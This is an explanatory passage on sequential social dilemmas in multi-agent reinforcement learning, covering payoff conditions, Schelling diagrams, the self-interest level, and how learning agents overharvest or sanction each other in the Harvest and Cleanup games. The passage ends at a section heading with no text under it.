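# Sequential social dilemmas and learned sanctioning in multi-agent reinforcement learning

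## Social dilemmas, norms and reinforcement learning: the background

Sequential social dilemmas are simulated worlds, much like simple video games, in which several computer-controlled players learn by trial and error whether to cooperate or act in their own interest. Researchers use them to study how groups exhaust or preserve shared resources, and how group members come to punish one another.

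One of the earliest examples is the orchard in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), where twelve agents (programs that each steer one figure around a map) are rewarded for picking apples. Apples grow back faster where other apples hang nearby, but once the agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows there again until the game resets after about a thousand steps. An agent with a small orchard to itself learned to leave enough apples to keep harvesting to the end, but the twelve agents together did not. Early in training, when they moved at random, they gathered almost as many apples as they ever would. As they got better at finding apples, they began to strip the orchard bare about halfway through each game, and at the worst point the group collected less than half of what it had by moving at random. The harvest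 recovered only after the agents learned to knock one another out of the game for a while, which left fewer pickers at any one time.

No agent was malfunctioning here. Each had become better at the very thing its designers rewarded, and the group was worse off for it.

### What makes a situation a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each individual gains by defecting, or fears exploitation by others, though all do better if all cooperate. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 4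 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

The four payoffs in a two-player game are labelled R (the reward for mutual cooperation), S (the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector), T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator) and P (the punishment for mutual defection). The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions. The first two are R > P and R > S. The third is 2R > T + S, which means that players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. The fourth is a motive to defect, which Leibo and colleagues classify as greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, while Chicken has only greed and Stag Hunt has only fear.

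| Game | R | S | T | P | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |

The remedy for defection depends on the motive behind it. A player who is confident that their partner will cooperate does best by cooperating too in Stag Hunt, but in Chicken that confidence makes defection more attractive.

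*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) divides social dilemmas with more than two players into two broad families. In a public goods dilemma, individuals must give something up to provide a resource that everyone can use, such as a clean river. In a commons dilemma, a personal benefit tempts individuals to overuse a shared resource that can run out. The orchard is a commons, as are fisheries, pastures and groundwater, where it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others.

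*Social norms and human cooperation*, a 2004 review by Fehr and Fischbacher, describes a public goods experiment used by economists. Each of *n* people receives an endowment *E* and decides how much of it to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by a number *b*, larger than 1 but smaller than *n*, and divides the result equally. A person who puts in one unit therefore gets back only *b*/*n* of a unit, yet if everyone puts in everything, each person ends up with *bE*, which is more than they started with. With an endowment of 20 and a multiplier of 2, each person ends up with 20 if no one contributes and 40 if everyone contributes everything. A commons has the opposite structure, in which a person who takes from the shared resource keeps the whole gain and the group shares the damage. A learning agent that does nothing therefore cooperates in a commons but free-rides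 in a public goods dilemma.

### How one agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by reward instead of by instruction. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. In the apple-picking game of Leibo and colleagues, the observation is a colour image of the map up to 15 squares ahead of the agent and 10 to either side. The agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. It receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

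The agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes is its policy. Training changes the policy so as to raise the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At that rate, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. So even an agent that could perfectly foresee the ruin of an orchard several hundred steps ahead would give it almost no weight compared with the fruit within reach.

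No one could write down the right action for every picture an agent might see. The agent relies instead on a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers ("deep" learning refers to the layers). In the method that both 2017 papers used, the deep Q-network, this function takes in the picture and puts out a score for each action. The score Q(o, a) estimates the discounted return from taking action a after observation o and choosing well from then on. After each step, training moves the score a little towards a better-informed estimate:

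Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

The reward just received is r, and max Q(o′, a′) is the highest score for any action at the next observation. The bracket is the difference between the network's estimate and the new estimate after one more step of experience, and α sets how much of that difference to correct. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score, but it sometimes acts at random because it cannot learn how good an action is without trying it. Leibo and colleagues began with purely random actions and reduced the random share to a tenth during training.

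Any cooperation has to come from the agent's own rewards, because the procedure contains no term for fairness, other players or the total harvest.

### What changes when several agents learn at once

The standard model for this case is the Markov game, in which several agents act at once, the state changes in response, and each agent receives its own reward. In the games discussed here, each agent also sees only part of the map. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest possible example, a Markov game with one state and two actions. A sequential social dilemma is, roughly, a Markov game with many states in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies, and the payoffs to those policies satisfy the same inequalities as in a social dilemma.

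Both groups of researchers used independent learners, which learn from their own observations and rewards and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Reinforcement learning algorithms were developed for a single agent in a world with fixed rules, where old experience remains good evidence. In the orchard, old experience becomes unreliable because the other agents are learning too. An agent that learned to leave a few apples for later while its neighbours were still poor at picking would find those apples gone once the neighbours improved. Because the agents keep adapting to one another, the usual reasons for expecting learning to settle on a good policy no longer apply.

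Leibo and colleagues accept this deliberately. They call independence a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents never reason about how the others are learning, and they think a model should capture the changing environment because real societies have one too. They aim to describe what happens when agents follow a given learning rule, not to prescribe the best rule. This is reasonable, but it limits the conclusions. A collapse in the orchard is evidence about these learners with these settings, and agents that used a different algorithm or discounted future rewards less might behave differently.

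Perolat and colleagues point out that even a clever agent that saw the trap could not escape it alone, because other agents would take the apples it spared. Escaping the trap therefore requires changing the other agents' behavior too.

### Norms, sanctions and punishment by bystanders

Human groups face the same problem and often solve it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying communities that manage their own fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), she presented evidence that people cooperate more than theory in the tradition of Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) predicted. That theory held that self-interested people would contribute nothing to a shared good unless the group was small or someone forced them. In laboratory experiments, people typically contribute 40 to 60 percent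 of their endowment in a single round. Contributions fall over repeated rounds, but not to zero. In every known self-organised regime that had survived for generations, members put resources into monitoring and sanctioning one another.

A sanction is an act by which one agent rewards or punishes another for its behaviour. In the regimes Ostrom describes, the first sanctions are often too small to make cheating unprofitable, but the offender learns that others noticed, and everyone else learns that someone is checking. Repeat offenders face heavier sanctions and may eventually have to leave. Sanctions can also be social. Among the Chisasibi Cree, who hunt beaver and fish around James Bay, people who break the rules of the hunt face disgrace.

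Ostrom defines social norms as shared understandings about which actions are obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Research on learning agents needs a definition based on observable behaviour, so it treats a norm as a pattern of behaviour that a group upholds by sanctioning departures from it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition of this kind and illustrates sanctioning with the car horn. A honk does no damage, but it stings because every driver knows that it expresses disapproval, and the general pattern of honking changes how people drive. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) separates conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, from "essential" norms, such as not littering. A convention needs no enforcement, because nobody gains by breaking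 it while others keep to it, so it is not a norm in the sanctioning sense. An essential norm requires people to act against their immediate interest, and this is the kind that is relevant to social dilemmas.

A scattered group needs some way to know what to punish. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) treats norms as classifications: the community sorts behaviour into what deserves approval and what deserves disapproval, and any representative member can be expected to share the verdict. An earlier paper, *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011), shows why a shared verdict matters. In its model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can cheat either of them and save the cost of delivery. No police or courts can enforce anything, so the buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for one period. Suppose the price is 10, the delivery cost is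 6 and the discount factor is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only the victim stops buying, the seller loses a profit of 4 in the next period, worth 3.6 today, and cheating is profitable. If both buyers stop, the loss is 7.2 and cheating is unprofitable. Deterrence therefore depends on the buyer who was not cheated, who must both see the act as wrongful and expect the other buyer to see it the same way.

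For Hadfield and Weingast, law begins when an identifiable institution, such as a court or a council of elders, deliberately chooses the classification. In ordinary social norms, the classification grows out of people's dealings with one another. Ordinary people can enforce both, and Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland and gold-rush California as places that had legal order without a central enforcer.

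The uncheated buyer in the model gains from keeping the seller honest, but real people sometimes punish when they have nothing to gain, which economists call third-party punishment. In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, a bystander watched two strangers play a Prisoner's Dilemma and could then pay to reduce either player's earnings. Each unit the bystander spent reduced the player's earnings by three. All were anonymous and would not meet again. Of 24 bystanders, 45.8 percent punished a player who had defected on a cooperator. Only 20.8 percent punished a defector whose partner had also defected, and hardly any punished mutual cooperators. A shared norm of "cooperate if the other does" explains this pattern well, while self-interest cannot explain it.

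The result supports only limited conclusions. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, note that bystanders punish less than victims do, and that the punishment in this experiment was too weak to make defection unprofitable. This may be partly because the design allowed only one bystander, and several together might have made defection unprofitable. When all members of a group can punish one another, the effect is large. In public goods experiments that Fehr and Fischbacher review, contributions fell over ten rounds without punishment, jumped to 65 percent of the endowment as soon as punishment became possible, and then rose to nearly 100 percent.

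Using sanctions to solve a social dilemma creates a second dilemma, which anyone simulating norms has to address. The punisher bears the burden of punishing, while the whole group benefits from the better behaviour that follows. Each member would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding.

### Writing rules in, or letting them arise

There are two broad ways to make a machine follow rules, which the machine ethics literature, including *Artificial morality* (2005), calls top-down and bottom-up. A top-down designer writes a rule into the program, such as never picking the last apple in a patch. A bottom-up designer sets up conditions in which agents learn, and any rules they follow emerge from that learning.

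A rule that designers write in is easy to inspect, but they must know the right rule beforehand and anticipate the cases in which it applies. Letting rules arise through learning removes that burden, but groups can settle on bad norms as readily as good ones. Vinitsky and colleagues observe that human norms sometimes entrench inefficient economies or discriminate against whole classes of people. Designers who let rules arise still have to build the environment. In the orchard, they chose the map, the growth rule, the reward and the beam with which agents could remove each other, and each choice affected what the agents could learn.

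Researchers first explored the bottom-up idea in computer simulations in the 1980s and 1990s, such as the political scientist Robert Axelrod's "norms game" of 1986. The players in these simulations followed very simple strategies in very simple worlds. In 2017, Leibo, Perolat and their colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, revived the idea using players that were controlled by neural networks and could move around a map.

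## How a social dilemma becomes a game that agents must learn to play

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates by picking the option called "cooperate", but a fisher cooperates over a whole season, by going out less often or throwing back young fish. The fisher also has to work out how to do this while seeing only some of what the other boats are doing. Leibo and colleagues built their 2017 model around this difference. In their games, an agent has to learn whether to cooperate and how to cooperate at the same time. Cooperation comes in degrees, and each player can see part of what the other is starting to do and react to it.

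### Gathering and Wolfpack

They tried this out in two games, each for two players on a grid, with episodes of 1,000 steps.

In Gathering, both players collect apples, which reappear a fixed number of steps after someone picks them. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player who takes two hits disappears from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to get the apples to oneself until the rival returns. Leibo and colleagues treated this aggression as defection and measured it by how often an agent fired while both players were on the map.

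In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward reflects the idea that scavengers may steal the carcass from a lone wolf, while two wolves can defend it. Cooperation means capturing the prey together and is measured by the average number of wolves present at a capture. Some pairs of agents learned to meet first and then hunt side by side, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

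Each agent learned independently with its own small deep Q-network. In Gathering, the agents trained for 40 million steps in many versions of the game, which differed in how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent was removed after being hit. The agents became aggressive where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and mostly left each other alone where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training, and when the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose. In Wolfpack, agents hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger and when a partner could share in the reward from further away.

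This is roughly what one would expect, which is reassuring about the model, but it doesn't show that either game is a social dilemma. Two agents that fight over scarce apples might be in a contest where they would be no better off if they both stopped fighting.

### From learned policies to a payoff matrix

To settle that question, Leibo and colleagues kept the four conditions from the previous section (R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and greed, T > R, or fear, P > S) but changed what the letters stand for. Write V(X, Y) for the discounted return that a player can expect from following policy X through the game while the other player follows policy Y. Then, for a cooperative policy C and a defecting policy D:

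R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D)

A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, for which these four returns satisfy the conditions from at least one state.

The researchers sort policies into the two sets by choosing a measurable behaviour, such as the firing rate in Gathering, and two cut-off values. A policy that scores below the lower value is a cooperator, and one that scores above the upper value is a defector. Policies in between belong to neither set.

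The returns of neural networks playing a video game cannot be calculated by hand, so the researchers estimated them from play, a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis. For Gathering, they took cooperators from versions of the game with plentiful apples and brief removal, and defectors from versions with scarce apples and long removal. They drew one policy of each kind for each player, played the four possible pairings, and entered the rewards in a two-by-two matrix. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled, and did the same for every combination of apple growth and removal time.

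Some versions of Gathering were not social dilemmas, and most of the rest had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take all the apples. The fear is of staying peaceful against an aggressive rival, because a peaceful player then never gets time alone with the apples. Although two aggressive players spend much of the game knocking each other out, they tend to take turns, so each gets some time alone. Wolfpack produced all three classic games (Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt), depending on the settings.

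Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) measured such a matrix in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. They put two agents on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Each agent earns 25 if they reach the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant, and −1 for reaching the stag alone. The defectors were agents that had settled on plants after ordinary training. To get cooperators, the researchers first trained agents in a version where plants were worthless, then moved them to the real game. In one version of the game, two cooperators earned about 15.3 each and two defectors about 2 each. When a cooperator met a defector, the defector earned about 2 and the cooperator less than 0.5. These payoffs create fear without greed, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Two cooperators earned well below the possible 25 because they did not always manage to hunt together.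 The matrix therefore describes a particular set of trained policies, and agents that coordinated better would have produced a different one.

### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents while keeping the games the same. More patient agents, which discounted future rewards less, defected more in both games, although patience usually makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, for instance, the seller stays honest only if next period's profits matter enough. In Gathering, however, an agent that chases and hits a rival loses time now but can later pick apples without competition. When apples grew back so fast that one agent couldn't pick them all, even patient agents left each other alone. Leibo and colleagues give this explanation only for Gathering, so the same result in Wolfpack remains unexplained.

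Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience (a million steps instead of 100,000) defected less in both games. The suggested reason is that more experience of the other player improves an agent's dodging more than its aim and, in Wolfpack, gives the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

Larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the larger networks helped agents learn the harder behavior, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. An agent in Gathering can pick apples with little regard to its rival, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is the simpler policy because hunting together requires each wolf to act on where the other one is.

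A matrix game cannot show how the difficulty of learning a policy affects behaviour. Its entries record only what each policy earns once an agent has it, and a player can choose either option with equal ease. Gathering and Wolfpack can both have Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, so someone who modelled them as matrix games would treat them as the same game and predict the same behaviour. One could adjust the payoffs to imitate the effect of a larger network, but the adjustment would have to favour defection in one game and cooperation in the other, and nothing in the matrix would explain why.

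The evidence for this is two network sizes in two games, with an explanation offered afterwards. The stag hunt on the small grid gives it some support. Yasir and colleagues made eight versions with identical rewards, which differed only in whether the starting positions and the stag's movements were random. In five versions, the agents came to hunt together most of the time. In the other three, all with a stag that moved at random, they settled on plants, and neither tuning the algorithm nor training it twelve times as long helped. Yet agents that had first practised in the version with worthless plants learned to hunt together in these three versions too. The obstacle was learning to do it. (Yasir and colleagues estimated payoff matrices only for the three versions in which ordinary training failed, so the comparison relies on the eight sharing the same rewards, not the same measured matrix.)

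Other players are a fixed part of an agent's environment only while their policies are frozen, as Garrido-Merchán notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). An empirical payoff matrix comes from matches between frozen policies, so it can accurately describe the outcome of training without showing how the agents reached it.

### More than two players

With five players who can each cooperate or defect, a payoff table needs 32 cells. But if the players are interchangeable, only the number who cooperate matters. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced the matrix with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Let R_c(l) and R_d(l) be the average payoffs to cooperators and defectors when l players in total cooperate. A player who has l cooperators among the others gets R_c(l + 1) by cooperating and R_d(l) by defecting. The diagram plots these two payoffs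 for every possible l.

In a game with five players, each can choose to contribute. A contribution subtracts 4 from the giver's payoff and adds 2 to every player's, including the giver's. When l players contribute, each contributor's payoff is R_c(l) = 2l − 4 and each non-contributor's is R_d(l) = 2l.

| Others who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for not contributing |
|---|---|---|
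| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |

Contributing always lowers a player's payoff by 2, whatever the others do, because the player gives up 4 and gets only 2 back. But each player earns 6 if all five contribute and 0 if none do.

The conditions for a dilemma carry over from the two-player case. Everyone must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (6 against 0) and to being exploited (6 against −2). There must also be greed, fear or both. Greed means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when many others cooperate, and fear means that it does so when few others cooperate. The example has both, since the payoff for defecting, in the last column, is higher in every row.

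Hughes and colleagues print the inequality R_d(i) > R_c(i) for both greed and fear, but taken literally it is too easy to satisfy. It compares a defector with a cooperator in the same group, whereas a player's incentive depends on how switching would change their own payoff. Suppose each contribution still cost 4 but gave everyone 5. Each player would gain 1 by contributing, so there would be no dilemma. Yet the defectors in any group would still earn 4 more than the cooperators, and the printed conditions would all hold. The two curves of the Schelling diagram are a better guide because they show the effect of switching.

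The diagram also shows the size of what Schelling called the minimum viable coalition, the smallest group whose members do better by cooperating than they would if everyone defected. In the example it is three, since two contributors only break even. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, note that dilemmas with a larger minimum coalition generally take more coordination to resolve. They also note that the definition covers only symmetrical games, where all players face the same payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) handles unequal players in two-player games by requiring the inequalities to hold for each player separately.

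Hughes and colleagues call one class of dilemmas intertemporal. In these, a defecting policy earns the most over the next few steps, and the harm comes later. The orchard from the previous section is one example. Gathering apparently isn't, because an agent that stops to fire at its rival earns less in the short run. That would explain why patience made agents more aggressive in Gathering, and it is a reason not to expect patience to have the same effect in every dilemma.

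### How strong is a dilemma?

The inequalities give a yes or a no. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, proposed a measure of degree. Suppose that all n players agree in advance to keep a share s of whatever they earn and divide the rest equally among the others. If player i earns rᵢ in the game, it ends up with

s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' earnings)

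The self-interest level of the game is the largest share of their own rewards players can keep while cooperation remains each player's best choice whatever the others do. A high level means a little sharing is enough. The lowest possible level for n players is 1/n, at which everyone receives an equal part of the total.

In the five-player example, a contribution lowers the giver's earnings by 2 and raises those of the other four players by 2 each. If players keep a share s of their earnings and give away the rest, the giver's gain is −2s + 2(1 − s), or 2 − 4s, which is positive only if s is below 1/2. With the payoffs listed in the previous section, the threshold for s is 3/4 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 for both Chicken and Stag Hunt. By this measure the Prisoner's Dilemma is the mildest of the three, even though it is the only one with both motives to defect.

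In games that agents have to learn, the self-interest level can only be estimated. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) trained seven selfish agents, then lowered s in steps until the group performed at its best. The estimated level was 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest, a version of the orchard, and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up, where apples grow only while someone cleans a polluted river. At these levels, an agent in either game would have to give away around 70 percent of what it earned.

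These figures partly reflect the difficulty of learning. Agents that had learned alone, and so had no selfish habits to abandon, came to cooperate while keeping a somewhat larger share of their own rewards. The order of the two games also varies between studies. Using *SocialJax*, a set of faster versions of such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the open orchard needed fully shared rewards, while agents did best in the river game when they kept some of their own.

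### Are the standard games really dilemmas?

The definition applies to a game plus two sets of policies. The experimenter supplies the policies, and how they are trained and classified can affect the payoffs. In Gathering, the cooperators were trained with plentiful apples and rivals that rarely fired, so they had little reason to learn to dodge or shoot back. Their poor results against defectors create the fear in the matrix, and may partly result from this training. If a researcher lowers the firing rate that counts as defection, milder policies are also classified as defectors, and T and P change.

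Some cut-offs are less arbitrary than others. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) studies a renewable resource and sets the cut-off at the largest harvest that still lets the stock recover as fully as it can. The labels therefore depend on the resource rather than on what the agents happened to learn.

Researchers also disagree about what the inequalities should be. Willis and colleagues objected in 2023 that the definition for many players admits games in which the group does best when somebody defects. They constructed one with three players, in which everyone earns 2 if all cooperate, for a total of 6. If one defects, that player earns 4 and the others 1.5 each, for a total of 7. They see this as a dilemma mixed with the coordination problem of who gets to defect. Their own definition requires every act of cooperation to raise the group's total,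 which excludes some familiar cases. In the stag hunt on the small grid, an agent that hunts while its partner forages lowers the pair's total from about 4 to a little over 2, so the game meets Leibo and colleagues' definition but not Willis and colleagues'.

The choice of policies has already caused at least one game, Externality Mushrooms, to be mistaken for a public goods dilemma. In this game, five agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 shared among everyone. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Agents that trained with five players from the start ate almost nothing but red. Willis and colleagues then trained agents alone and added companions one at a time. These agents ate more green mushrooms, and each generally earned more for itself by doing so, because it also received a share when other players ate the new green mushrooms that grew.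 The red-eating agents, which had seemed to be defecting, had missed a policy that was better for themselves, because its rewards came too late for them to connect with the cause. The game also failed Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, since their Schelling diagram showed that the group's total was highest with one defector.

Other checks used different policies and reached different verdicts. Hughes and colleagues made their cooperators and defectors by changing the game so that some agents could not pick apples in sparse patches, or could not clean. Guo, Shi and colleagues trained cooperators on a shared reward and defectors on their individual rewards. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, did no training. They instructed a language model, GPT-6-Luna, to care either about the whole group or only about its own score, in versions of the orchard and river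 games that had hidden rules. The table compares the three most recent checks.

| Source | Orchard | River | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues (2025) | greed and fear | dilemma | no dilemma |
| Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) | fear only | greed | fear |
| Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) | greed and fear | greed only | not tested |

The games differ somewhat between sources, so the policies may not explain every disagreement. They are a likely cause in the mushroom game, because the *SocialJax* defectors learned from individual reward, much like the earlier agents that misled observers. The language models raise a different problem, because their labels come from an instruction rather than from measured behaviour. The selfish instruction did not forbid cleaning, so a "defector" could clean the river whenever that seemed worthwhile.

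Both the orchard and the river game are dilemmas by all three checks, which is good evidence that the conflict does not depend on one way of making policies. The checks give different reasons for defecting in the orchard, and therefore different predictions about whether agents would hold back if they could count on the others to do so.

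## Harvest and Cleanup: how selfish learners use up or neglect a shared resource

Researchers now call the orchard game Harvest and the river game Cleanup, and much of the later work on learned cooperation uses one or both. Harvest is a commons dilemma in which agents do damage by picking too much, while Cleanup is a public goods dilemma in which they do damage by leaving the cleaning to others.

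### How the two games work

In Harvest, an agent earns 1 for every apple it collects. Each empty apple square may grow a new apple at every time step, and its chance of doing so depends on how many apples stand within two squares of it. Perolat and colleagues set these chances in 2017:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
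| 5 or more | 10% |

Suppose five apple squares form a plus sign, far from all other apples, so that each lies within two squares of the other four. An agent that picks all five earns 5, and the patch stays bare for the rest of the game. If the agent always leaves three apples, each of the two empty squares has a 5 percent chance per step of growing a new one. That yields about one apple every ten steps, or roughly 100 over a 1,000-step game. Leaving four would halve the harvest, since only one square could regrow, and leaving one or two would cut it by more than half. The agent has to learn how many apples to leave from an image of only part of the map, while other agents pick from the same patch.

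In 2018, Hughes and colleagues changed the chance that an apple regrows to 0.5 percent with one apple nearby, 2 percent with two and 5 percent with three or more. On their map, a few apples link one patch to the next, and a careful agent leaves those and harvests where apples are dense. Willis and colleagues used a version with seven agents and six patches, four large and two small.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on water elsewhere on the map. Waste appears in the water on about every second time step until 40 percent of the water is covered. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and stop growing at 40 percent. Each game starts just past that point, so no agent can earn a reward until one walks to the water and removes waste with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no reward, and the new apples grow in the field, closest to the agents that stayed there. Because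 waste keeps appearing, the cleaning has to be repeated.

### Four measures of a group

Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the whole group because a single agent's score was a poor indicator of the group's behavior.

| Measure | Definition | With 12 agents and 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | the group's total reward divided by the number of steps | depends on the map |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns | 1 if all earn the same, 1/12 if one agent earns everything |
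| Sustainability | the average time step at which agents collect rewards | about 500 if they collect evenly throughout |
| Peace | the average number of agents that are not in time-out | 12 if nobody hits anybody |

The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality in economics. If agent i earns Rᵢ over a game and there are N agents, then

Equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all returns)

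If two agents have returns of 3 and 1, the numerator counts their difference of 2 once in each direction, which makes 4. The denominator is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16, so equality is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. If one agent had the entire return of 4 and the other had none, equality would be 0.5. The lowest possible score is 1/N, so scores for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. The formula also assumes that returns are positive and can give meaningless results in games where fines push the total towards zero.

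Sustainability and efficiency both have gaps as measures. Agents that strip the orchard at an even pace in the first 200 steps rightly get a low sustainability score, about 100, but a group that picked only a handful of apples near the end would score very high. Efficiency doesn't measure how the apples are shared. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports that the agents with the largest total harvest in its version of Harvest got there through extra production, almost all of which went to one agent. Such gaps matter more when researchers train agents to raise the measures directly, as Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) do in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*

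### Twelve agents in one orchard

In the 2017 experiment, every agent had a time-out beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. A hit did not immediately change anyone's reward, but the target could not pick apples while it was away, and the shooter lost a little time chasing and aiming. Forty hits in a game would lower the peace measure from 12 to 11.

Perolat and colleagues divide the agents' learning into three phases, which they call naivety, tragedy and maturity. Naivety lasted until about game 900. The agents at first wandered at random, then gradually learned to walk towards dense clusters of apples. Firing gained them nothing while apples were plentiful, so they soon stopped, and peace rose. Sustainability was already falling, because the agents were collecting their apples earlier and earlier in each game.

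The second phase, the collapse, began around game 900 with a sharp drop in sustainability. At the lowest point, the agents gathered less than half as much as agents playing randomly had.

Recovery began around game 1,500, when the agents started fighting. Where apples were scarce, agents learned that hitting a rival left its apples for them. They then gradually learned to fire where apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. Agents in time-out were not picking apples, so the orchard lasted to the end of the game.

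Later writers explain this recovery differently. Caftory and colleagues say that in the last phase agents adopt more sustainable harvesting strategies and balance immediate reward against the survival of the commons. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, attribute the recovery to the exclusion of competitors and say that voluntary restraint played no part. The evidence favours Wu and Silva. The harvest recovered as peace declined. Agents that had learned to hold back would not have needed the beam, but sustainability was considerably lower when Perolat and colleagues reran the experiment without it.

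The recovery may also be fragile. Wu and Silva trained ten agents with the same kind of algorithm, the deep Q-network, in their own version of Harvest, which also had a time-out beam. The average harvest peaked near 67 apples per agent early in training, then fell to about 50 and stayed low, although training continued for more than 5,000 games. The agents also came to collect apples earlier in the game, on average at about step 260 instead of step 480. They saw only five squares in each direction, while the 2017 agents saw 20 squares ahead. This may have given them fewer chances to aim at a rival, but the two versions also differ in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

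### Territory, walls and the incentive to fight

When only one agent can reach a resource, it is no longer a commons, and that agent has a strong incentive to conserve it. To test whether an agent could learn to secure sole access by force, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to patrol a small part of the map and drive the others out. It kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory and collected more than any of the unarmed agents, which stripped most of the rest of the orchard.

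They then armed all the agents again and built four maps that differed in how easily an agent could keep others out. Two had walled regions with a single entrance each, one had walled regions with extra entrances, and one had no walls. Returns were more unequal where exclusion was easier, because the first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up on the basic single-entrance map, but never did on the second, where one region had denser and therefore faster-growing apples. An early lead brought no lasting advantage on the two more open maps.

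To see what incentives the agents faced, Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams in which the choice was between a policy that uses the beam and one that does not. After 3,000 games, an agent earned more with the beam than without it, however many of the others went without. If each agent follows its own interest, all twelve will fire. Yet the average return was highest with seven agents that never fired and five that did. (A conference reviewer of Perolat and colleagues thought six looked higher on the plot, but the conflict between individual and group is the same either way.)

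The group did not do best when no agent used the beam, either. None of these agents had learned to pick with restraint around others, so some removals helped everyone. After only 500 games, the diagram had instead shown that each additional agent without the beam lowered the returns of all the others, whether or not they had it. The agents' skills had changed but the rules had not, so the same map posed a different strategic problem at different points in training.

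### People in a similar commons

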